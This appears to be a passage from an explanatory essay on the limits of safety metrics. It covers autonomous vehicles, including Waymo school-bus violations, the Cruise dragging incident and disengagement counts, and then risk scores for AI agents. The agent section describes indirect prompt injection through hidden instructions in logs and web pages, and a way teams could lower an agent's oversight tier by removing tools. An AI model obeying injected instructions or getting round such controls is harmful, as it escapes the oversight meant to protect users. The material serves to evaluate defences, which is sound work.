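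The outside evidence is less settled than a fixed score of 100 would imply. Tesla's *Article 39*, which presents evidence for exemptions from vehicle rules, reports 74–84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking with FSD than in manually driven Teslas. Braking activations are another surrogate measure, and the result also reflects the work of human supervisors, who may take over before an emergency develops. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, objects that the company's safety figures do not list deaths separately and that Tesla's loss rates in insurance data are unremarkable. Those rates, however, cover all driving in Teslas, with or without FSD. According to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, the American insurers' association NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity, cause and repair cost of crashes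 before insurers price automated miles differently.

Even if a score of 100 for FSD miles is about right today, it is a constant, so it would stay the same if a software update made FSD follow too closely or brake too late. The manual score also leaves out the five seconds after the driver switches FSD off. If a driver takes over and brakes hard in that time to avoid a crash, the manual score doesn't drop. That is fair to the driver, but the score for the FSD miles doesn't drop either, so an emergency that the software caused can have no effect on the combined score.

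The first version of the Safety Score had a smaller loophole of this kind. It did not count collision warnings while Autosteer, Tesla's lane-keeping system, was engaged, but it included Autosteer miles in the rate of warnings per 1,000 miles. Someone with 10 warnings in 500 manual miles had a rate of 20, and driving another 500 miles on Autosteer cut it to 10. Tesla had fixed this by version 2.1, which divided by manual miles only.

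### California's disengagement counts

Companies testing automated cars in California have had to report disengagements, the occasions when the safety driver takes over or the system gives up control. Journalists and companies often used these reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already rejected the count as a substitute for crash data. It is also a poor target, because a company can improve it without making its cars safer.

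The simplest way to improve the figure is to drive easier miles. In a hypothetical example, a company's cars have 2 disengagements in 100,000 test miles in quiet suburbs and 10 in 20,000 miles downtown. The total is 12 disengagements in 120,000 miles, or one every 10,000 miles. If the downtown miles no longer count, the figure improves to one every 50,000 miles, although the cars drive the same as before.

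This can happen even if companies keep driving downtown. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* explains that companies have to report disengagements only for testing, not for operations under a deployment permit. A company has a legitimate reason to move its most mature service to a deployment permit, but the move makes its reports from different years hard to compare. Counting disengagements can also affect safety directly, since a safety driver under pressure to keep the count low may wait too long before taking over.

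California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing disengagement reports with other data and adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* lists system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the things companies must now report. Inside Global Tech notes that the duties depend on the permit type and whether the vehicle needs a driver. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue notices when they see an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic law.

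Police notices are harder for a company to influence because an officer decides whether to write one, though their number also depends on how closely the police watch. Hard-braking counts are easier to influence, because a company can lower them by making its software look further ahead or by making it less likely to brake for yellow lights, just as some Tesla drivers said they were less willing to brake for them. Regulators would need data on traffic violations and crashes alongside the braking count to tell which change the company had made.

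### Scores that improved driving

Pursuing a score can also make driving better. In CleanTechnica's *I’d Bet Tesla’s “Safety Score” Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021), a Tesla owner wrote that he had become obsessed with how he braked, turned and followed other cars, and that he believed the overall effect on drivers was good. The user who reported running yellow lights later posted a score of 99 after "driving like grandma all weekend". These accounts are as anecdotal as those of worse driving. Both effects are plausible, even in the same driver, who may leave more space on the motorway but brake less at junctions.

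The evidence is stronger for driving software. Zimmerlin and colleagues used CARLA's measures to find out which training examples produced better driving. The rule-based program that served as a teacher slowed down for pedestrians who were still hidden behind parked cars, so the camera images that the models learned from didn't show the reason for slowing. When the researchers changed the teacher to brake later and more sharply, about 4 metres from a clearly visible pedestrian, the models that learned from it hit pedestrians about a quarter as often. The teacher's rate of pedestrian collisions did not change. The new teacher would probably score worse on Tesla's hard-braking measure.

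TransFuser++ also completed 67% of the routes in Bench2Drive without an infraction, compared with 33% for the best earlier system. Early stopping can't explain this, because an unfinished route doesn't count as a success. It wouldn't raise the driving score there either, because the routes are only about 150 metres long. It would do so only if the infractions in an average kilometre cut the penalty factor to about a thousandth of its value.

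Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, later added a module to TransFuser++ that estimates collision risk from recent video. The driving score rose by 14%, much less than with early stopping. But the penalty factor improved by 19% and the completed distance by 7%, whereas early stopping had improved the penalty factor by cutting the completed distance to a sixth.

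## Failures the measures do not register

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses. They broke the law without hitting anyone, and a time-to-collision (TTC) record of the same trips would have shown no problem. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, all 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and a stop sign extended from its side. The rule protects children who cross in front of the bus, where an approaching driver may not see them.

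### Passing a stopped school bus

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The company designs its software to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus and drive it on to clear the way. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo attributes 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November to this behaviour.

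None of the usual measures would register a car passing a stopped school bus. The car is in another lane and not on a collision course with the bus, so the time to collision is infinite. Post-encroachment time (PET) requires a second road user to cross the same patch of road, and often nobody does. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes an incident in Austin in which the car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street. If the student had reached the car's lane four seconds after the car left it, the PET would have been four seconds, which would have looked like a comfortable margin.

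Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) comes closest to registering a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus, because its fourth rule requires extra care where something blocks the view. But a car travelling at 5 mph that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² stops within 1.5 metres, so it could pass the bus slowly and satisfy a rule about hidden pedestrians while still breaking the law. NAVSIM's extended score has a gate for traffic lights but none for school-bus stop arms.

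The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about a single incident. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded the violations and the school district reported them to the police, according to Education Week (2026). In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) reminded Waymo on NHTSA's behalf that the district had documented 19 violations by 24 November. The district had asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school.

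Waymo updated all its driverless cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December to record the repair, but the cars continued to pass school buses illegally. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Austin's count of violations had reached 24 by 20 January 2026.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not regulate vehicles, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Even though the software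 no longer treated blocking the bus as a concern, it could still act on a wrong answer from a person.

NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the fix was adequate. In its filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and dates most of those it identified to after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential. If the total includes the 12 citations that Waymo reported, more than 12 incidents must have followed the fix. A query can lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

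Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and citations don't capture every violation. The company's own monitoring found the first violation, and nobody issued a citation for it. The number of citations also depends on how many buses carry cameras and what the police do with the footage.

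Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Six vehicles passed the bus on 12 January: one Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do this before deciding on the recall. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers helps estimate how much danger the cars added to the street, but it doesn't make a software fault acceptable when the company can repair it in every car at once.

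### Hazards that are not road users

TTC, PET and RSS distances compare the positions of two road users, so they do not register a hazard in the road itself. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives loss of control as the risk. An analyst could calculate the time until the car reached the water, but the value could be just as low for a harmless puddle, so someone has to decide in advance that a car must stop for deep water.

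Closed roads caused a similar problem. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned motorway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active roadworks. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Swerving between cones to avoid traffic could have improved a car's TTC record if no worker or machine was in the way. Waymo restricted motorway driving twice while it looked for the causes, then recalled 3,871 vehicles.

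### Perception errors inside the measure

The software in the flood detected the hazard but responded badly, whereas the software in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, never correctly identified her. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, on the night of 18 March 2018 when the car hit her at 39 mph. The NTSB's 2019 accident report lists how the software classified her and predicted her path in the last six seconds. The table adds the TTC that each prediction implies.

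| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted movement | Implied TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | Infinite |
| 5.2 s | Other object | Stationary, outside the path | Infinite |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the path | Infinite |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary, or along the next lane | Infinite |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the path | Infinite |
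| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Infinite |
| 1.5 s | Other object | Stationary, partly in the path | 1.5 s |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the path | 1.2 s |

The sensors had detected her from about 110 metres away. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so she appeared to be standing still. The software also made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

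Calculated from the pedestrian's actual movement, the TTC 5.6 seconds before impact was about 5.6 seconds, and the required deceleration was a gentle 1.8 m/s², approximately. By the time the software determined that she was in the car's path, the required deceleration had risen to 8 m/s². The software then did not brake for another second, because Uber had built in a delay to prevent braking for false alarms.

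A runtime measure computed from the car's own perception inherits any errors in that perception. A monitor using TTC or RSS would have received the same wrong positions and predictions, so it would have rated the car's speed as safe until the last second or so.

The same dependence distorts safety statistics drawn from the car's logs. Suppose cars running two versions of the software each encounter 100 pedestrians on a collision course. One version detects 95 of them in time to log a conflict and the other detects 80, so the version with worse perception logs fewer conflicts and appears safer.

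Investigators could see the error in Tempe because they had a body, a bicycle and video to compare with the software's record. Detecting such an error before a crash requires data from sensors that aren't subject to the same errors, such as a roadside lidar unit or a separate system in the car. The Volvo that Uber used had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off while the test software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter for the investigation, and its system avoided the pedestrian in 17.

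The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. A number calculated from trajectories would not reflect any of these failures. A test car has the same time to collision whether its driver is attentive or distracted, until the driver needs to intervene.

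### Conduct after an impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. In its November recall report, Cruise said the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was.

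The minimum time-to-collision (TTC) had already reached zero at the first impact, so dragging the pedestrian afterward could not lower it further. A person trapped under a car moves with it, so the closing speed is also zero. Post-encroachment time (PET) does not apply because it measures the gap between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, and here there was no gap. A crash count records one collision with an injured pedestrian whether the car stays put or drives on, although the dragging added greatly to the harm.

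RSS handles this case slightly better, at least in theory. A car that has stopped because its distance was unsafe may not set off until the distance is safe again, and the distance to someone under the car is zero. An analyst applying this rule to the true positions would therefore find a violation. The car could not apply the rule because its software no longer had the woman's position, the same problem as in Tempe.

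Video from the car showed what had happened, but the public learned of it slowly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, saying it had learned of the second movement from another government agency. Cruise estimated in its recall report that, without a fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few test programmes drive enough miles to encounter such an event.

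### Harm outside the measured pair

A driverless car that stops in front of a fire engine poses almost no risk of a collision. Its TTC is infinite, and if the engine halts behind it there is no PET to record. Under RSS, a stationary car isn't closing on anyone. But the delay can harm a patient or a building several streets away. San Francisco's fire department found such cases in its crews' reports and had logged more than fifty by August 2023. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) gives responding to emergency vehicles as an example of competent driving that TTC-based measures can't assess. It proposes a separate test criterion for each skill, though it would still add the results into an overall score.

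TTC also misses the risk of driving fast past parked cars that may hide pedestrians. As with the pedestrian who steps off the kerb in the RSS example, the car's speed beforehand can determine whether it stops in time. But until a hidden child runs out, the TTC is infinite at any speed. If the child stays on the pavement, the TTC record for a fast drive looks no worse than the record for a slow one.

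RSS has a rule for blocked views, but someone has to specify where hidden people might be and how fast they might run. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. By Waymo's account, she ran out from behind a tall SUV and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before the impact. Such quick braking would improve the car's TTC score, but TTC doesn't measure whether 17 mph was a sensible speed beside a school at that hour.

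Sudden braking endangers people in the vehicle behind. If two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 15 metres apart, and the front one brakes to a stop at 7 m/s², a following driver who reacts in one second can just avoid a collision by braking equally hard. A driver who takes a second and a half would need to brake at 13 m/s², which is more than the car can manage, and will crash. If the front car braked because its software detected an obstacle that wasn't there, its log will contain a short TTC followed by a prompt response, which looks like good driving.

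Time-to-collision (TTC) can detect the danger of being hit from behind after hard braking if the analyst calculates it for the car behind. Many scores leave that car out or, like NAVSIM's collision gate, do not penalize most impacts from the rear. In August 2024, Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 robotaxis to resolve a federal investigation into unexpected hard braking. Reports of other vehicles running into the back of Cruise's cars had prompted the investigation.

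### The crash rate of a whole fleet

Counting outcomes avoids many of these problems. An injury counts the same whether it was caused by bad perception, poor speed choice or phantom braking, and nobody has to anticipate the mechanism. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 92.1 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Its comparison with average human drivers counts every crash, regardless of fault. Waymo publishes the differences both as percentages and as numbers of crashes, so readers can work out the approximate totals.

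| Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 841 (82%) | about 1,025 | about 185 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 357 (82%) | about 435 | about 78 |
| Serious injury or death | 55 (95%) | about 58 | about 3 |

The last row depends on a count of only three, which is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8. Chance alone therefore leaves a range of about 85% to 99% for the reduction, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

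Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. The results therefore provide little evidence about safety on rural roads. An earlier version of Waymo's page used human crash rates for surface streets, but motorway miles need a separate benchmark.

Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A car driven by a person always has someone inside who can get hurt, but an empty robotaxi doesn't, so Waymo's injury rate would be lower even if its cars drove no better. The effect is probably modest. If a third of injury crashes hurt only people in the car under study, and half the miles were empty, Waymo would record a sixth fewer injury crashes than if its cars were always occupied. Correcting for that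 would lower the 82% reduction in injury crashes to about 78%. Airbag deployments, which depend much less on whether anyone is inside, are also down 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo had the higher rate in only one of the four cities, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The data end in 2024, when Waymo had barely started driving in Austin, so the higher rate there could easily be chance.

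A rate per mile also leaves out the total number of crashes in a city. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its rate per mile fell. The falling rate matters more if robotaxis replace human driving, but if they add miles that nobody would otherwise have driven, some of those crashes are extra.

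These data show that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than average drivers in the places where they operate. They don't cover failures without a collision, such as blocking an ambulance or passing a bus illegally. They also can't rule out a rare, serious fault. If Waymo's cars had a defect like Cruise's that caused one serious-injury crash every 100 million miles, it would add about three such crashes over 271 million miles. That would roughly double the fleet's total, but the published reduction would fall only from 95% to about 90%.

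### Whose risk the average counts

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that a better average safety record is not enough to call a fleet safe. The fleet may still shift risk onto particular groups or behave dangerously in ways the company could correct.

In a hypothetical city, human drivers injure 100 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. An automated fleet doing the same driving injures 30 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total injuries fall by half, from 120 to 60, but pedestrian injuries rise by 50%. Many of the pedestrians will never ride in the cars, so they bear more of the risk and receive less of the benefit.

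The reply is that total harm matters most. In the example, a net 60 fewer people are injured each year, and blocking the fleet to protect 10 pedestrians would leave 70 more occupants injured. Kalra and Groves made a related argument in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They modelled several futures and found that allowing automated cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers generally saves more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Waymo applies the same reasoning to its own fleet. It estimated that, at four million miles a week, the fleet was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days, and it cited doctors who regard such a record as a public health breakthrough.

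For pedestrians as a whole, Waymo's data show no sign of the shift that Koopman worries about. In a study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists and motorcyclists. Quartz reports a 93% reduction for pedestrians over more than 220 million miles. But these figures average over all pedestrians, and children getting off school buses are a tiny share of them. With only about 185 injury crashes in total, the data can't show whether the cars endanger these children more than human drivers do.

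The argument about correctable faults is harder to answer with totals, because a regulator considering a recall compares a faulty car with the same car repaired, whereas Kalra and Groves compare automated cars with human drivers. By the regulator's standard, an excellent average is no reason to leave the fault in place. Repairing it also reduces total harm, unless the repair keeps safer cars off the road for long.

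Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how the Austin district's request would have affected serious-injury crashes. They imply that the cars prevent one such crash for every 4.9 million miles. Suppose the company drove 400,000 miles a week in the city, a tenth of them while children were travelling to or from school, and that human drivers would have driven all of those miles instead. Stopping at those times would have led to one additional serious-injury crash in a little over two years. It would also have removed whatever risk the cars posed to children at the bus stop, which nobody has measured.

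## Risk scores for AI agents

Nobody has measured the risk at those bus stops, but an engineer would know to measure positions, speeds and injuries. An AI agent, a system that acts through tools such as email or a code interpreter, has no position or speed. Researchers and security groups have still begun to give agents risk scores, numbers meant to express how much harm an agent or one of its actions may do. As with cars, people want to use the scores to approve systems, decide which ones need attention and stop dangerous actions in time.

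### Rating a single action

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose scoring each action before the agent takes it. A language model lists the circumstances that bear on the action, such as an untrusted website, and the dimensions along which it could do harm, such as privacy or consent. It then rates each combination from 0 to 1. If s is the rating for circumstance c on dimension d, p the share of that circumstance within the dimension, and u the weight of the dimension, the score is

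$$\gamma=100\times\frac{\sum_d u_d\sum_c p_{c|d}\,s_{c,d}}{\sum_d u_d}.$$

The risk score is a weighted average. Under the sample thresholds, the agent may go ahead if the score is below 30, needs safeguards if it is at least 30 but below 60, and must ask a person if it is 60 or higher.

In Satta Chiris and Mishra's example, a web agent is about to submit someone's personal data to an untrusted site to open an account. The action scores 58, with high ratings for consent (0.80) and autonomy (0.72), so the agent has to confirm the email address and verify the user first. If the five dimensions have equal weights, a consent rating of 0.90 would have raised the score to 60 and sent the case to a person. A language model's ratings of the same thing can easily differ by 0.10.

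The average has the same weakness as a weighted driving score. Suppose an agent is about to delete a database, and the action gets 1.0 for irreversibility and 0.1 on each of four other dimensions. With equal weights it scores 28, and the agent is allowed to go ahead. AURA also calculates how unevenly the risk is spread, which here is 72 on a scale of 0 to 100. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review when the average is low and the spread is high. But their sample thresholds use only the average, so an operator who copies them would let the deletion through.

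The AURA paper illustrates the method with this one case and doesn't compare scores with what agents later did. AURA stores its ratings and reuses them for identical actions. This saves money and keeps scores consistent, but a mistake in the first rating recurs until somebody corrects it.

### What a tool can do and what a request makes it do

A command-line tool can list the files in a folder or send the passwords in it to a stranger. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *STARS*, therefore calculate two scores. The capability score depends on the tool's permissions, description and origin, and is the same for every request. The request score depends on what the user asked for, how sensitive the data are, what has happened earlier in the task, and whether untrusted content is flowing into a risky operation such as running code. By default, the combined score is

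$$R=0.55\,R_{\text{capability}}+0.45\,R_{\text{request}}.$$

Suppose the command-line tool has a capability score of 0.8. The overall risk score is 0.49 for listing files, which has a request score of 0.1, and 0.85 for sending passwords, which has a request score of 0.9. A scanner that uses only the tool's capability score would rate both the same.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of 3,000 proposed tool calls, each labeled allow, escalate or block. They held back 450 calls involving indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or file. Another 450 test calls were of kinds that also appeared in the training data. The ranking figure in the table is the average share of truly dangerous calls as a reviewer works down the list, so higher is better. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between the score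 and the benchmark's risk level.

| | New attack type: ranking | New attack type: calibration error | Familiar types: ranking | Familiar types: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.364 | – | 0.169 | – |
| Capability score | 0.339 | 0.298 | 0.188 | 0.149 |
| Existing tool scanner | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.169 | 0.318 |
| Request score | 0.405 | 0.289 | 0.195 | 0.216 |
| Combined score | 0.439 | 0.298 | 0.204 | 0.277 |

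The combined score ranks calls best in both tests, but only by a small margin. On the new attack type, the capability score ranks calls worse than a random order would. On familiar requests, the combined score has nearly twice the calibration error of the capability score, so a combined score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance of harm.

Zhang and colleagues had no independent risk ratings on a continuous scale, so they built each target risk level from the call's label (65%) and a rule of thumb (35%). This affects calibration but hardly affects ranking, since the calls they count as dangerous are the ones labelled "block". The labels are judgements about what should happen to a call, and the benchmark has no records of actual harm to compare with the scores.

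As with time-to-collision (TTC), the results depend heavily on the threshold. Zhang and colleagues compared two settings that ranked the calls identically. On the new attack type, the lenient setting caught 16% of malicious calls, blocked no harmless ones, and let agents complete 89% of their tasks. The strict setting caught 52% of malicious calls but blocked 34% of harmless ones and cut task completion to 51%.

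### Ranking whole agents

Banks keep inventories of their statistical models and grade each one by how much damage an error could do. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, extend the practice to agents with the score

$$R=0.6\,(I\times A)+0.4\,T.$$

I is the impact of a mistake, from 1 for looking up information to 10 for writing directly to a trading system without human confirmation. A is autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. T is the total score for the agent's tools, capped at 20. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5, one that reads external data adds 1, one that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes adds 5. An agent with 28.5 points or more is in Tier 1, which has the strictest tests, and one with fewer than 15.2 is in Tier 3.

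For the trade-execution agent in their inventory, I is 10, A is 5 and T is 13. The score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 13 = 35.2, which matches the published value.

Very different agents can get the same score. An agent that prepares wire transfers and has an employee approve each one might score the same as an agent that files internal notes and refers only unusual cases to a person.

| | Payment agent | Filing agent |
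|---|---|---|
| Impact (I) | 8 | 2 |
| Autonomy (A) | 1 | 4 |
| Tools (T) | 8 | 8 |
| Score | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Score if nobody reviews its actions | 27.2 | 9.2 |

Both are in Tier 3. But if the employee routinely approves transfers without reading them, the payment agent's autonomy is effectively 5 and its score should be 27.2. The same lapse hardly matters for the filing agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj's own inventory has a similar near-tie. A market-data agent with an impact of 6 and an autonomy of 4 scores 18.0, and an agent that calculates exposure to trading partners, with an impact of 8 and an autonomy of 3, scores 18.2. A data retriever and a log reader tie exactly at 3.2, but their inputs are identical.

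The tool score is capped at 20, which keeps an agent with dozens of harmless tools from looking dangerous. Narayanan and Nagaraj include a document indexer with 60 read-only tools, which gets 9.2 points overall and stays in Tier 3. The cap works less well within the tool score itself. The indexer gets 20 points there, more than the trading agent's 13, and an agent with four irreversible tools gets no extra points for a fifth.

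Narayanan and Nagaraj also say that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but they prove only that tools alone cannot take an agent above Tier 3. An agent with an impact of 9 and an autonomy of 5 has 27 points without tools, which puts it in Tier 2. Eight read-only internal tools add 1.6 points and move it to Tier 1. A team could therefore avoid the stricter tests by disconnecting a few of these tools, without making the agent any less dangerous.

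Narayanan and Nagaraj have tested the framework in one simulation, with 17 invented agents. When they made the trading agent fail its test, the system blocked the six agents that depended on it directly or indirectly. This confirms that the code follows its rule, which is to block every dependent agent. A second component, which looks for changes in an agent's written reasoning, flagged all seven agents whose reasoning the researchers had changed by a large amount and none of the other ten. That test used random vectors in place of written reasoning, so it provides little evidence about real agents and none about harm.

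### Scoring security flaws

Security teams commonly rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OWASP, a nonprofit organisation for software security, has extended it to agents in a system called AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The formula is

$$\text{AIVSS}=\left[B+(10-B)\times\frac{F}{10}\times E\right]\times M.$$

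B is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten factors, such as the agent's autonomy, memory and ability to change its own code. An assessor rates each factor 0, 0.5 or 1. E is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if no attack is known. M is 1 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, a crafted message passes through a customer-service agent and crashes the agents behind it. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1, and its factors add up to 8. With a demonstrated attack and no safeguards, the result is 7.1 + 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 9.35, which rounds to 9.4. This raises the flaw's rating from "High" to "Critical", which starts at 9.0.

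The formula compresses scores near the top of the scale. For an agent with the same factors, every flaw with a CVSS score of 5.4 or more becomes critical, although 5.4 is only medium under CVSS. The safeguard multiplier lowers scores. With strong safeguards, a 10 falls to 6.7, so no flaw can rank above medium, and even partial safeguards rule out "Critical". One judgement on a three-step scale can therefore outweigh everything else in the calculation. OWASP tells assessors to assume weak safeguards unless they can show otherwise, and describes the 0.67 multiplier for strong safeguards as a provisional value that needs calibrating against real deployments.

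Critics have long objected that CVSS does arithmetic with ranks. An assessor can say that full autonomy is riskier than partial autonomy, but has no evidence that it is exactly twice as risky. Suppose one agent has two factors at the full level and another has five at the partial level. Their sums are 2.0 and 2.5, so the second agent looks riskier. Counting "partial" as 0.3 instead of 0.5 would be just as defensible, but it would lower the second sum to 1.5 and reverse the order.

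AIVSS inherits this problem and adds ten more ratings. OWASP tells users not to average the scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. That is sensible advice about the output, but the formula has already added and multiplied the input ratings as if they were measurements. Oddly, OWASP treats the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful because it crosses a band boundary, but not the much larger difference between 7.0 and 8.9.

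Lakera, a company that sells AI security products and favours AIVSS, says CVSS has two other weaknesses: analysts score the same flaw differently, and it is poorly suited to attacks in which exploiting one flaw makes it possible to exploit another. OWASP's worked examples show how to apply the AIVSS formula, but not that two assessors would get the same score or that flaws with higher scores do more damage.

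### Harm built from harmless steps

Minimum TTC records the worst moment of an encounter but not how long the danger lasted. Scoring an AI agent's actions one at a time similarly misses harm that builds up through repetition. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a log entry containing hidden instructions and restarts a service, which it has permission to do. If it keeps restarting the service, nobody can use it. But if each restart scores 10 out of 100, the average and maximum scores are still 10 after two hundred restarts.

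RATION, which researchers at the AI search company Perplexity developed with two universities, keeps running totals. A language model turns the user's request into explicit limits, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum of three emails. The system also sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. Each threshold is a level that 95% of harmless past runs of similar tasks stayed below. When a call would push a run over one of these thresholds, the system holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider.

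Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated attacks. In the hardest, DTap, the share of successful attacks fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, while agents completed slightly more of their tasks under attack (69.1% compared with 65.7%). In the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The researchers also switched the controls on one at a time to see which ones mattered.

| Controls in use | AgentDyn: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack | DTap, telecom tasks: successful attacks | DTap, telecom tasks: tasks completed under attack |
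|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% | 42.3% | 80.6% |
| User's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% | 17.2% | 79.3% |
| Plus user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 63.0% | 14.7% | 78.5% |
| Plus list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 63.6% | 6.4% | 77.0% |
| Plus thresholds from past runs | 1.4% | 57.3% | 6.4% | 79.2% |

Checks on single actions stopped most attacks. Checks on total risk scores stopped many of the rest on AgentDyn, but the thresholds set from past runs prevented some tasks from being completed there and stopped no further attacks on the telecom tasks.

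Like driving measures trained on normal traffic, those thresholds detect unusual behaviour, which is not the same as dangerous behaviour. If three thresholds each catch 5% of harmless past runs, between 5% and 15% of harmless runs will exceed at least one. Asking an agent to reconsider after a false alarm causes little disruption, but stopping the task would cause more.

### Harm that arises between agents

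A score for each agent can miss failures that appear only when agents work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers on the same jobs. All the agents ran on the same Anthropic model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

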